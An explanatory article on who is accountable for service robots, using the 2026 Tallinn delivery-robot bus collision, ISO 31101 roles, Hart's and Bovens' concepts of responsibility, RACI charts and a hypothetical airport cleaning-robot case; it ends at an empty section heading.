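# Accountability and decision authority for service robots in use

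## Service robots, the parties around them, and the senses of "responsible"

A service robot performs useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation. Service robots carry meals along pavements, move supplies through hospitals, clean airport floors and guide visitors through shopping centres. Most of the people around them did not choose to deal with a robot and have not been trained to. Accountability concerns who must answer for what a robot does to those people. Decision authority concerns who has the power to approve its work, stop it, and investigate and explain its behaviour. Lawyers, safety engineers, managers and philosophers have all written about these matters, and nearly all of them use the word "responsible", often with different meanings.

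### The Tallinn accident of 26 October 2026

At about six in the evening on Monday 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot drove through a red light onto a pedestrian crossing at Luise and Tehnika streets in Tallinn, Estonia, as a city bus approached. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), the bus driver and other road users saw the robot coming. The driver braked hard and standing passengers fell, but the bus still hit the robot. Tallinn Transport, the municipal bus company, reported up to nine people injured. The injured people were bus passengers who had no dealings with the robot. Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, wrote that a camera on the bus recorded the impact, which pushed the robot across the roadway.

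The two sides disagree about what the robot did next. Loštšin (2026) reported for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, that the robot left before the police arrived. Andrei Novikov, a member of Tallinn Transport's board, said on television that it had driven away and that the police would investigate why. A company official told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," a remark that Wilkins (2026) repeated in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. Tallinn Transport added that a participant in a traffic accident who leaves without meeting their legal obligations may be committing an offence.

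Starship's operations chief, Pepe Aaviksoo, denied that the robot had fled. According to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Kaper's story, he said the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes before a support team got involved and got it off the road. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives a different order of events. In that account, Starship says telemetry (the data the robot sends back to the company) showed that the robot first moved to a safe spot beside the road and then stood there for several minutes. Wilkins wrote that the robot reportedly carried on with its delivery.

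Some of the disagreement may come from describing the same events differently. If the robot waited ten minutes and then drove off before the police came, it would have "stayed" according to Starship and "left" according to Tallinn Transport. But the accounts do not all fit together, and the evidence most likely to resolve the differences is the telemetry, which Starship holds.

Starship said the robot misread the red light because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood. IT之家 reports that Aaviksoo also said a light sensor had not worked properly and the company would fix it. "There are many lessons to be learned, but exceptional situations do occur," Aaviksoo said. The individual conditions do not seem exceptional, since Tallinn is dark at six in the evening in late October and city junctions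 often have lit advertisements, but the combination may have been rare. Whether anyone should have foreseen it depends on what somebody had checked at that junction before the robots began to use it.

Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record. It also announced software changes, according to *Starship Technologies*, the AI Incident Database's list of the company's reported incidents. In an earlier Tallinn collision, in April 2020, a delivery robot struck the wheel of a turning bus in the Mustamäe district, and nobody was hurt.

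The published accounts do not identify who approved that crossing. Somebody may have driven the route, looked at the lights and approved it. Or a software team may have released a version that let robots judge any signal by camera, in which case the approval covered every crossing in the city and nobody considered this one individually.

Who could withdraw the robots is a little clearer. Starship rerouted them, so the company was able to take a whole fleet off one junction. The rerouting does not show whether an employee on shift that evening could have done this without asking a superior, or whether anyone outside the company (the city, the police, the bus operator) could have ordered it.

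Three parties were in very different positions to explain the event. Aaviksoo explained it in public, speaking for the company that made the robot and chose what to release. Tallinn Transport, the bus company, could show the collision with its own camera footage but could hardly know how the robot's software had classified the light. The police had the job of establishing the facts.

### What counts as a service robot

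ISO 8373:2021, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines a service robot as a robot in personal or professional use that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment.

Under these definitions, the line between industrial and service robots depends on use, so the same mechanical arm is an industrial robot when it welds car doors and a service robot when it fries chips in a restaurant kitchen. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and a machine with a human helper on call is still a robot. According to IT之家's summary of Starship's website, 99% of the movement of the company's robots is autonomous, and they have completed more than ten million deliveries. In a service that size, the remaining 1% is a lot of movement,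 and if people step in for it, they are part of how the service works even though passers-by cannot see them.

### The parties in ISO 31101

The most useful vocabulary for the organisations around the robot comes from ISO 31101, *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots — Safety management systems requirements* (2023). A safety management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to keep a service safe. The standard covers services in "unstructured human spaces", where trained and untrained people mix, and aims to protect users and third parties. ISO's examples are giving directions in an airport or shopping mall, carrying goods to hospital patients and delivering food to restaurant customers.

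ISO 31101 deals with the risk that remains after a robot has been designed, so it is not a product safety standard. A robot can meet every design requirement and still be dangerous on a particular staircase. In the final draft, ISO describes a loop between the company that supplies the robot and the company that provides the service. The supplier passes on information about the robot's proper use, and the service provider operates within that information and reports back what it learns. At the Tallinn junction, such a loop could have passed on the fact that lit advertisements confused the robots, if anyone had noticed it earlier.

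The same 2023 draft defines the parties. The central one is the *application service provider*, the organisation that takes the initiative in planning, implementing and providing the service. This organisation, in plainer language the deployer, has "overall responsibility" for the service, explicitly including safety. It may hand the daily running of the robots to an *operator agency*, which has the responsibility to manage and operate them and can be a department of the deployer or a separate company. In ISO's example, a restaurant is the operator agency, the waiter who enters the table number and sends the robot off is the operator, and the diner is the user, because ISO counts anyone who receives the benefit as a user.

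The *robot system provider* is the supplier. Often it only sells a general-purpose robot, but many services need a custom system with extra sensors, barriers or communication links. A deployer that does this integration itself also takes on the supplier's role, including certifying, where necessary, that the system meets the relevant safety standards. If it pays someone else to do the integration, the contract determines how much of the role the contractor takes on.

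| Party | Name in ISO 31101 | What it does | In the Tallinn accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Robot system provider | Designs, builds or integrates the robot system | Starship |
| Deployer | Application service provider | Plans and provides the service; has overall responsibility for it | Bolt or Starship |
| Operating contractor | Operator agency | Runs the robots day to day | Starship, according to The Machine Record |
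| Operator | Operator | Starts, supervises or remotely assists a robot | Not publicly named |
| User | User | Receives the benefit of the service | The customer waiting for the delivery |
| Third party | Third party | Neither uses nor runs the robot, but feels its effects | The bus driver and passengers |

The deployer's row is the hardest to fill in. Kaper wrote that the robot belongs to Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, and that Starship developed it. The Machine Record describes it as a Bolt delivery robot that Starship operated. The AI Incident Database lists Starship as both developer and deployer. Under ISO's definition, the deployer is the company that took the initiative in planning and providing the service, regardless of whose logo is on the robot or who owns it. If that was Bolt, then Bolt had overall responsibility, even though Starship built the robot and commented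 afterwards. Starship's arrangements also vary from place to place. When a freight train ran over one of its robots at a railway crossing in Oregon in 2022, the same database listed Oregon State University as the deployer and Starship only as the developer.

Several provisions in ISO 31101 make it harder for a deployer to shed that overall responsibility. If a deployer outsources a function, its management system must still cover that function, though not the company doing the work. Hiring another company to run the robots day to day therefore does not relieve the deployer of responsibility for safety. Trials count as a service, so a deployer cannot avoid the requirements by saying the robots were only being tested. Several organisations may also meet the requirements jointly, provided that together they meet all of them.

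That last condition guards against gaps, but it does less to prevent overlaps, where two companies each have a claim to the same decision and each assumes the other has made it. The meaning of "overall responsibility" is also unclear. ISO states that the standard is not intended to increase or change an organisation's legal requirements, so the phrase does not by itself mean that the deployer must pay the injured passengers. It could reasonably mean either that the deployer has certain duties or that the deployer deserves the blame when things go wrong.

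### Hart's senses of responsibility

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart analysed this ambiguity in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) through a story about a ship's captain in which "responsible" changes meaning several times. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The doctors thought he was responsible for his actions, but he thought the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. The courts found him legally responsible, and Hart's narrator adds that he is morally responsible too. Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, and divided liability into legal and moral kinds, which makes five senses in all.

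*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a position. A hospital logistics manager whose job includes deciding which corridors the supply robots may use is responsible for those corridors, whether or not anything ever happens in them. Hart thought the word "responsibility" fitted best where a person has a whole sphere to look after, with fairly complex duties that require care and attention over a long time. A porter whose duty is to press the start button when a light comes on would hardly be said to have a sphere of responsibility.

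*Causal responsibility* means having helped to cause something. It implies no judgement, and objects and weather can have it as well as people. According to Starship's explanation, the illuminated advertisement was partly responsible, in this sense, for the robot entering the road. The robot caused the driver to brake, and the braking caused the falls. The driver was therefore also causally responsible for the falls, but nobody seems inclined to blame the driver.

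*Legal responsibility*, or liability, means that the law requires somebody to compensate, obey an order or face punishment. The law sets the conditions, which often include fault and a causal link, but not always, and an employer may have to pay for harm that an employee did. Liability is clear in another Tallinn accident. On 23 July 2026 a Bliq taxi collided with a car at an intersection while an operator about 15 kilometres away controlled it remotely. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* explains that Estonian law regards the remote operator as the driver, with full responsibility for the vehicle. Liability is less clear in the delivery robot's case. Tallinn Transport spoke of a "participant" in an accident who leaves the scene, but as far as the published accounts show, nobody was driving the robot, either on site or remotely. A prosecutor would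 have to find a person or a company to treat as the participant. The Machine Record links no regulator's or court's document to the case so far.

*Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame. Whatever a court decided, most people would blame a manager who had read three reports of robots misreading lights beside bright signs but kept the route open because the detour would slow deliveries. (Nothing suggests that this happened in Tallinn.) If there had been no such reports, and the engineers had tested the robots at night, in the rain and beside advertisements and found no problems, the company might still owe the passengers compensation, but it would be much harder to say who had behaved badly.

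*Capacity responsibility* is the ability to understand what rules or morality require, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly. Hart's doctors meant this when they called the captain responsible for his actions. Adults ordinarily have it, small children have it only in part, and a delivery robot does not have it at all. The official in Tallinn was therefore right to add "if you can put it that way". To flee is to leave because one wants to escape the consequences, and a robot that rolls off to its next stop has no such wish. Saying that it ran away can draw attention away from the people who decided how it should behave after a collision.

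Hart also thought that punishment is fair only if the person had both the capacity to do the right thing and a fair opportunity to use it. A robot operator with good judgement who watches a dozen video feeds and gets two seconds' warning on one of them has the capacity but arguably no real opportunity. This is one reason why a person's role is not enough to determine who deserves the blame.

The sentence "Starship is responsible for the accident" can make several claims, depending on the sense of "responsible", and each needs different evidence. Telemetry and footage would largely settle the causal claim. The legal claim depends on Estonian statute and perhaps the contract with Bolt. The moral claim depends on what particular people at the company knew, and when. Even if all three claims were settled, it could still be unclear whose job it had been to look at the junction.

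### Looking forward and looking back

The senses also differ in time frame. Role responsibility mostly concerns what a person should see to from now on, while causal, legal and moral responsibility mostly concern what has already happened. Capacity is a condition for both, since it makes no sense to give duties to someone who cannot understand them, or to blame that person afterwards.

People easily shift between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility, because failing in a forward-looking duty is the most common ground for backward-looking blame. If a robot knocks over a patient on an unmarked ramp and the hospital manager never walked the corridors, criticism starts with her role. But the duty and the blame don't always fall on the same person. A patient may fall even though the manager did everything her role required, and a visitor with no role may deserve most of the blame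 for moving a warning sign as a joke.

Starship's rerouting shows why the difference is useful. Taking robots off a junction is a forward-looking act, which a company can do within the hour without first deciding who was at fault or admitting anything. If every precaution after an accident counted as an admission of fault, lawyers would have a reason to advise against precautions. But precautions are not a complete response, because a software update does nothing for the nine people who may have been hurt.

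### Accountability as a relation to a forum

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and more useful than everyday usage, which often treats "accountable" as a synonym for "responsible".

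The definition requires an obligation to explain, so a company that explains itself only when it suits the company is being open but is not yet accountable. Publishing a report on a website is not enough either, because the forum must be able to ask questions. Bovens treats transparency as a help to accountability, not as a form of it. Giving an account also differs from merely telling a story because the company may face consequences, though these need not follow in every case or be fines.

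One event can also have several forums. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and notes that the actor may be a whole organisation, its head or an individual employee. In Tallinn the press was a weak forum. Aaviksoo answered reporters' questions, but no reporter could compel Starship to hand over the robot's logs. The police are a stronger forum because their findings can lead to a penalty. Tallinn Transport asked hard questions in public and passed something like a judgement, but it was also a party to the collision, with its own driver and injured passengers to think of. The passengers had the best claim to an explanation but, without a lawsuit or an insurer, hardly any means to demand one.

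Bovens' definition also shows why a robot cannot be the accountable party. A robot cannot justify itself to a forum in any sense that matters to the forum, and no consequence would mean anything to it, so somebody else has to be accountable. This is true even if the robot keeps a log that is better evidence than anybody's memory, or produces a fluent sentence about why it crossed.

Bovens later observed, in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), that many people use "accountability" for a virtue. They call a company accountable to praise it for being frank and conscientious. A company can have this virtue without the mechanism of accountability if it answers to nobody. From here on, "accountability" means the mechanism, which is harder to arrange than the virtue for service robots.

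### The RACI chart

Managers divide up responsibility with a RACI chart, a table with tasks down the side and people or teams across the top. Each cell holds one of four letters. R (*responsible*) marks whoever does the work, and A (*accountable*) marks the person who answers for the result and usually signs it off. C (*consulted*) marks people whose views the others must seek before the work goes ahead, and I (*informed*) marks people who are only told about it. The Project Management Institute's *PMBOK Guide* describes the chart as a common form of responsibility assignment matrix.

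The chart's main rule is that each task has exactly one accountable person (A). Several people can share the work, and any number can be consulted. But if two managers are both accountable for approving a crossing, each can reasonably assume that the other checked it. If no one is accountable, the task is left to whoever chooses to take it on.

The chart's letters only partly match the philosophers' terms. R is a narrow kind of role responsibility, a duty to carry out a task without Hart's sphere of care. A is closer to what Bovens meant, but it is incomplete. The chart shows who must answer, but not the forum they answer to or the possible consequences.

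Charts that include machines usually give them an R but never an A. Defenders of this restriction often cite a training slide, attributed to IBM and dated 1979, to the effect that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Below is an invented chart for a delivery service, with the letters as columns to make it easier to read.

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
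|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a crossing for use after dark | Route planner | City operations manager | Supplier's engineers; city traffic office | Operators on shift |
| Cross the road on a given evening | Robot | City operations manager | Operator, if the robot signals for help | Control room |
| Take robots off a crossing after an accident | Operator on shift | City operations manager | Nobody | Deployer; police; bus company |

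The middle row differs from the others because no manager can inspect each crossing before it happens. In ordinary project work, the accountable person can inspect the one bridge or report before signing it off, but a robot crosses roads thousands of times. The manager's accountability for the middle row therefore has to rest on her approval, in the top row, of a *kind* of crossing under stated conditions, and on how reliably she would learn of changes to those conditions. If a new advertisement goes up beside the traffic light and nobody tells her, the table still lists her as accountable.

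Aviation researchers have found that this arrangement creates extra work for people. *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation* (2014), by Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh, distinguishes authority, meaning who carries out a function in the cockpit, from responsibility, meaning who is answerable for its outcome. When the automation has authority for a function but the pilot has responsibility for it, the pilot must also monitor the automation. The paper treats such mismatches as something to measure when judging a division of work between people and machines. The R-but-never-A rule creates this mismatch in every row where a robot appears, so a chart with no row for monitoring leaves out work that somebody will have to do.

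A RACI chart works inside one organisation, where someone at the top can insist on a single accountable person, but service robots nearly always involve more than one company. Starship could name its own manager as the accountable person for the junction at Luise and Tehnika streets, and Bolt could name one of its own. Each chart would follow the rule, but the junction would have two accountable people. ISO's definition of the application service provider helps by identifying one organisation with overall responsibility for the service. Further argument is still needed to settle which organisation should be accountable for the outcome, and which person within it. Naming a manager as accountable also doesn't give her the power to close the crossing, and whether she can fairly be called responsible without that power is a separate question.

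## Why a role alone does not make someone responsible

Most people would say it is unfair to make a manager answer for a crossing that she has no power to close. The argument for this view has four steps.

1. An appointment to a role gives a person duties.
2. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she could affect it, could know of the danger, and was capable of acting on that knowledge.
3. An appointment by itself supplies none of these three things.
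4. So an appointment by itself does not make a person deserve blame for the outcome.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 is close to a definition of a role. Premise 3 is compatible with the fact that real appointments usually bring more than a title. A new head of safety may get a budget, a login and a stop button on her first day, and her colleagues may start paying more attention to her. But the login, the button and the attention are what let her prevent harm, and they would work just as well without the title. Most of the dispute is about premise 2.

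The argument concerns blame because other kinds of responsibility require less control. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, the philosophers van de Poel and Sand (2023) imagine someone who suddenly slaps the person she is talking to. The victim can reasonably demand an explanation, even if it turns out that a medical condition caused the movement and blame would be out of place. On this view, accountability requires only a reasonable suspicion that the person had control. A safety manager may therefore have to explain an accident before anyone knows whether she could have prevented it.

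### Control, knowledge and capacity

In 2015 Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart published a book about who deserves blame when a large group does harm. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* lists their five factors as knowledge, causality, freedom to act, wrongdoing and capacity. Causality and freedom to act together make up control, so premise 2 covers every factor except wrongdoing. A role is relevant to wrongdoing because neglecting its duties is wrong. An appointment therefore contributes something to blame, which may be why people so easily treat it as sufficient.

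On a demanding view, a person can be blamed for an outcome only if she could have brought about a different one. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call this ability *regulative control* and think that something weaker, *guidance control*, is enough for blame. As van de Poel and Sand explain the theory, a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from her own way of deciding, and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Guidance control over an outcome also requires, roughly, that a different action would have led to a different outcome if no outside event had interfered.

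Even this condition may be too strict. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, who know nothing of each other, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so none of the three could have saved the lake by holding back, yet it seems wrong to excuse them all. Van de Poel and Sand therefore try a looser condition, that the person's action makes the difference in at least one possible scenario. Each person in the lake case meets it, because their dose would have been decisive if only one of the others had poured. They admit that this condition may be too loose. The same problem can arise with robot fleets. Suppose a new route needs signatures from two of three managers, and all three sign without reading the file. Each can say that her refusal would have changed nothing, but as in the lake case, this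 seems a poor excuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists four things a person may have to be aware of to be morally responsible for an action: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. In its example, a man starts a treadmill by pressing a button he thinks is a light switch. A manager who raises the robots' top speed while thinking she is adjusting a display is similarly unaware of what she is doing.

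Premise 2 requires only that the person *could* know. Van de Poel told Quartz that knowing something might go wrong differs from having been able to know it, with many degrees in between. If blame required actual knowledge, a manager could avoid it by never opening her post. But someone with unlimited time could discover almost any fault, so a sensible standard is what a careful person in her position would have found out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes beliefs that someone is consciously considering from beliefs that she holds without thinking about them. A manager who read about a faulty sensor in March and did not think of it in June may still have had the belief, and forgetting is a weaker excuse than never having been told.

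Ignorance sometimes excuses people who helped to cause an accident. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) describes a database of more than 100,000 road-sign images, some of them mislabelled. Engineers use it to train a self-driving car, the car fails to recognise a stop sign, and an accident follows. The database's curators helped to cause the accident, but they never expected anyone to use their images in a safety-critical system. Blame might fall instead on the engineers who chose an unsuitable source.

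Capacity in premise 2 includes both Hart's general ability to understand and follow rules and what engineers call ability. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) use that term for the skill to perceive what a system is doing, obtain and analyse information, decide and act, along with resources such as tools and time. A manager who learns that the robots' brakes are failing may have the authority to stop the robots but not know which console menu to use.

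### Keeping responsibility in step with authority and ability

Engineers have arrived at a similar position while designing machines that share control with people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues (2012), who hold that ability should not be smaller than authority, and authority should not be smaller than responsibility:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

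A person should be responsible only for tasks she has the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks she is able to perform.

It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they have no authority over. Giving authority to someone who lacks the ability to use it is mainly a danger to everyone else, because they rely on a safeguard that does not work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the examples of a driver who has the final say over a fully autonomous car but has stopped paying attention or lost the skill to drive it, and a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off an AI system's recommendations. On their account, a robot can also have ability and authority, but somebody has to trace what it can do and is allowed to do back to the responsibilities of engineers, operators or managers.

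The inequality limits how much responsibility a person can have but sets no minimum. Someone with a stop button, good information and no assigned duties therefore satisfies it, and an organisation could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues fix this by adding that those who exert more control should carry more of the responsibility.

### Three managers of one fleet

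A hypothetical airport runs one fleet of cleaning robots across three terminals. The robots are bad at detecting thin objects, and in each terminal they have twice brushed against a traveller's walking stick. Staff have reported every near miss. Then, in each terminal, a robot knocks away a traveller's stick, and the traveller falls and breaks a wrist.

Ruth is head of robot safety in Terminal A and read both reports, but only the cleaning contractor can stop the robots there. When she asked the contractor to keep them out of the departure hall at busy times, it said it would look into the matter.

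Colin runs the contractor's control room from Terminal B. He is allowed to stop one robot or all of them without asking anyone, but his job description covers clean floors and does not mention safety. He watched both near misses on his screen.

Agnes, in Terminal C, has the same title as Ruth and the same stop button as Colin. But staff in her terminal file their reports with the robots' supplier, and none of those reports reached her.

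| Sense | Ruth: title, no button | Colin: button, no title | Agnes: both, but no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role duties | Yes: inspect, warn and press for changes | On paper, only clean floors | Yes, including finding out about near misses |
| Causal responsibility | Little, unless pressing harder would have worked | Yes, by leaving the robots running | Yes, by leaving the robots running |
| Accountability | Yes: she should explain what she did with the reports | Yes, though no chart is likely to list him | Yes: she should explain why she heard nothing |
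| Blame for the injury | No, if she did what she could | Yes | Depends on why the reports never reached her |

All three have Hart's capacity responsibility. Whether any of them is personally liable depends on local law, and an injured traveller may well have a claim against an employer instead.

Colin is more to blame than Ruth, although nobody gave him responsibility for safety. He had seen the danger, could have stopped the robots, and knew which button to press. A person who is running a machine and sees that it may injure someone has an ordinary moral duty to stop it, even if their contract doesn't cover safety. If the contractor docked Colin's pay for every stoppage, he would have a better excuse, and some of the blame would belong to whoever set the penalty.

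Agnes knew that the robots were running and that she could stop them, but she did not know what they were doing to people with walking sticks. Not knowing such facts can keep someone from recognizing a duty. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* discusses a woman who thinks the climate is not changing and so concludes that she has no obligation to do anything about it. The paper calls this mistake derivative moral ignorance. Similarly, Agnes had heard of no near misses, so she saw no reason to restrict the robots.

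If the supplier told her that there had been no incidents, she has a good excuse. If she went eight months without asking why machines among crowds of travellers had produced no complaints, she deserves some blame. And if she sent the reports elsewhere to avoid dealing with them, her ignorance is no excuse, because she had control when she made that choice. Similarly, Hart's drunken captain could not steer safely once he was drunk, but he could have stayed sober.

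### Strict liability, ministers and captains

The law can hold people liable even when they are not at fault (*strict liability*) or for someone else's actions (*vicarious liability*), as Ryan Conmy and colleagues explain. If a robot company must compensate a traveller even though nobody at the company did anything wrong, it may seem that someone can be responsible without having control.

Liability often doesn't require control over the harm. Van de Poel and Sand suppose that the slap seriously hurt the victim. Once the person who slapped has regained control of her movements, she should help and call a doctor, even though nobody should blame her. She only needs control over the remedy. Philosophers disagree about how far this goes. Hart tied moral liability to blame, while Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm can sometimes be enough. Neither view undermines Premise 2, which concerns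 blame. Legal rules that impose liability without control also tend to apply to manufacturers, owners and employers, who have money or insurance and some say over how much risk to run, so they give little support for making Ruth pay. A law that punished her personally for an injury she could not prevent might deter somebody, but it would be unfair to her.

Some leaders seem to be responsible by title alone. A minister may resign over the mistake of an official she has never met, and a ship's captain may answer for a collision that happened while he was asleep. When Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light in 2015, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, quickly resigned and, according to Quartz, "accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing". *Research funders’ roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish research funding, calls this practice *hierarchical* responsibility,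 meaning that the highest-ranked person should take responsibility however many others were involved.

People in high office normally have a great deal of control, however, though it is control over arrangements and may not be visible on the day of an accident. Van de Poel and Sand use the example of a public transport director who must see to it that passengers travel safely. Following the political philosopher Robert Goodin, they take "seeing to it" to mean making sure that a process will bring about the result, checking from time to time that it still works, and changing it if it does not. The director hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and has mechanics inspect them. She has then done her duty even if a storm wrecks a bus, but she may deserve blame for a crash she was nowhere near if it happened because nobody had checked the brakes for a year. The sleeping captain also had control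 over arrangements, having chosen who stood watch and given the orders for the night.

Resigning isn't always an admission of blame, either. A parliament or a board may impose it as a consequence, or it may let someone with more public trust take over the repair. A minister who took office the day before an old failure came to light should explain it and put it right, but few people would blame her for it. As Quartz notes, Winterkorn could be legally accountable as head of the company without being morally responsible for everything the company did. Ruth is as exposed as a minister but has none of a minister's powers.

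### What a powerless manager still owes

Ruth did have some options. She could have demanded a stop button, gone over the contractor's head to the airport's operations director, or resigned, so keeping the title and doing nothing would also have been a choice.

Van de Poel and Sand help explain why this objection has considerable force. When other people give someone responsibility for something beyond her control, they at first create only a political or legal task. If she voluntarily accepts it, it becomes a moral responsibility, and she is then obliged to extend her control. In one of their examples, a diplomat or politician whose job is to solve the conflict in the Middle East cannot have the necessary control on the first day. In another, a resident worried about traffic in her neighbourhood has no power over speed limits, but she can put up warning signs, organise the neighbours or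 run for the city council. Ruth accepted her post, so unless somebody misled her about it, she took on a duty to seek the means to do it properly.

She therefore still has several duties, even though she lacks power. She should read the reports, ask in writing for a stop button, and tell the director that the contractor has not acted. She should refuse to sign anything that describes the departure hall as safe. She should also tell her colleagues plainly that she cannot stop the robots, because her title may reassure people who would otherwise act. A terminal manager who thinks the head of robot safety is handling the problem will not call the contractor himself.

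If Ruth neglects these duties, she deserves blame for the neglect. Whether she is also to blame for the broken wrist depends on whether the step she neglected had a real chance of working. Under the loosest condition that van de Poel and Sand consider, one more email need only have made the difference in some possible scenario, and we can always imagine a contractor who happens to read it and act. They suspect that this condition is too weak, and Ruth's case supports them. A fairer test is whether such requests usually succeed at her airport. She shares the blame for the injury if the director had agreed to every similar request, because her silence then made a difference. But if he had refused four times, a fifth email would probably not have prevented the injury.

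How far Ruth must go depends on the stakes. In deciding when someone is obliged to take on a new responsibility, van de Poel and Sand consider how serious and urgent the situation is, the person's special ability to deal with it, and her connection to it. If the robots scuff suitcases, Ruth might need to mention it in the monthly report, but if they break someone's bone every week, she might need to write to the regulator. Resigning is a doubtful remedy. It would end her part in the arrangement and might embarrass the airport into acting, but it might also remove the only person who reads the reports while the robots keep operating. She would also lose her salary, which is a lot to ask unless the danger is serious.

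### Who withheld the power

If Ruth's lack of power excuses her, the airport seems to have a reason to create more posts like hers. It could give someone an impressive title but no stop button, and then nobody would be to blame when a traveller fell.

But Ruth's excuse does not cover whoever decided that only the contractor could stop the robots, since that person could have decided otherwise. Suppose the operations director signed that contract and later turned down Ruth's request for a button after reading her account of the near misses. He could affect the outcome, knew of the danger, and was capable of acting on what he knew, so under premise 2 he has no excuse, though Ruth does. Withholding a power is a way of exercising control, so he remains responsible even if he gives other people titles. Treating a title as enough to make its holder deserve the blame would create a worse incentive,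 because the director could then protect himself by hiring someone to hold the title.

The reply is weaker when no single person withheld the power. Perhaps a purchasing officer copied the contract from an older one, a lawyer deleted the clause about a stop button for insurance reasons, and a budget committee refused to pay for a second console. None of them had heard about the walking sticks. Van de Poel and his co-authors call this the *problem of many hands*. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes their definition, under which a group can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome although none of its members can. For example, the group may have been able to foresee a harm that no member could have foreseen alone. Here the airport would be responsible as an organisation while every employee had an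 excuse, and Ruth's powerless post would have shielded them all, though nobody intended it to.

The premises do not solve this problem, but good records make it rarer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log the human decisions behind a system's design, use and policies, so that people can later trace a consequence to the decisions that led to it. A name and a date beside the deleted clause would show who gave the power away. Ruth's emails help for a similar reason, because once the director has read them, he can no longer claim that he did not know, even if he never answers.

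### Two repairs

An airport with a manager in Ruth's position can give her the controls, or it can move the responsibility to whoever already has them.

Giving Ruth the controls means giving her more than a right to be consulted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book on AI systems that write software, distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. In an advisory review, a reviewer's rejection may be recorded but the work can still go ahead, whereas at an effective gate the rejection changes what can happen next. Ruth's request to the contractor was advisory. To prevent the next accident, she would need a stop button that works without the contractor's agreement, the incident reports, and enough training and time to use both. If she had the button but not the training, she would have enough authority for her responsibility but lack the ability to use it well.

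The alternative follows a rule that Jarmak uses as a heading, "Assign responsibility only where control exists". In Terminal B, the airport could have the contractor write safety into Colin's job description, tell him what counts as a reason to stop a robot, and promise not to penalise him for stopping one. Colin is well placed to prevent the next fall because he is watching the screens when a robot approaches a walking stick. But he cannot easily get the robots' sensors replaced or the contract rewritten, and his employer earns its money by keeping the robots running. Moving the responsibility to him therefore suits decisions about stopping a robot better than decisions about whether such robots belong in a departure hall. Agnes needs only the reports that now go to the supplier, not a new title or button.

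If the airport won't make either change for Ruth, it should at least stop calling her head of robot safety, because the title will lead other people to assume that she can stop the robots.

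## Shared work and blame that falls on the operator

In the airport example, one director had decided that Ruth should not have a stop button, so that director could be blamed. Most robot services divide the work among more people. Engineers at the supplier train the software, a planner at the deployer picks the routes, a contractor hires the operators, and a city official signs the permit. The robot makes thousands of small decisions that none of them sees. After an accident, each of them can blame the others or the machine, and the operator may end up with the blame only because the operator was closest.

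### Many hands

The problem of many hands is older than robots. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask of each official whether she helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted voluntarily. An official who says "someone else would have signed it" is denying that her signature mattered, and one who says "I wasn't told" or "I had orders" is denying that she acted voluntarily.

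Thompson's method suits accident investigations because an investigator who stops at "the company failed" has not identified anything a particular person should do differently. But the method can fail to find anyone responsible when every member of a group has a good excuse. Good records only partly help, because, as Ryan Conmy and colleagues point out, the developers, suppliers, managers and regulators of an autonomous system make more decisions affecting safety than anyone could feasibly document. They cite Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) for the view that organisations should build responsibility into their structure in advance. For a robot service, that means choosing beforehand the few decisions that need a named person responsible for them.

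### The responsibility gap

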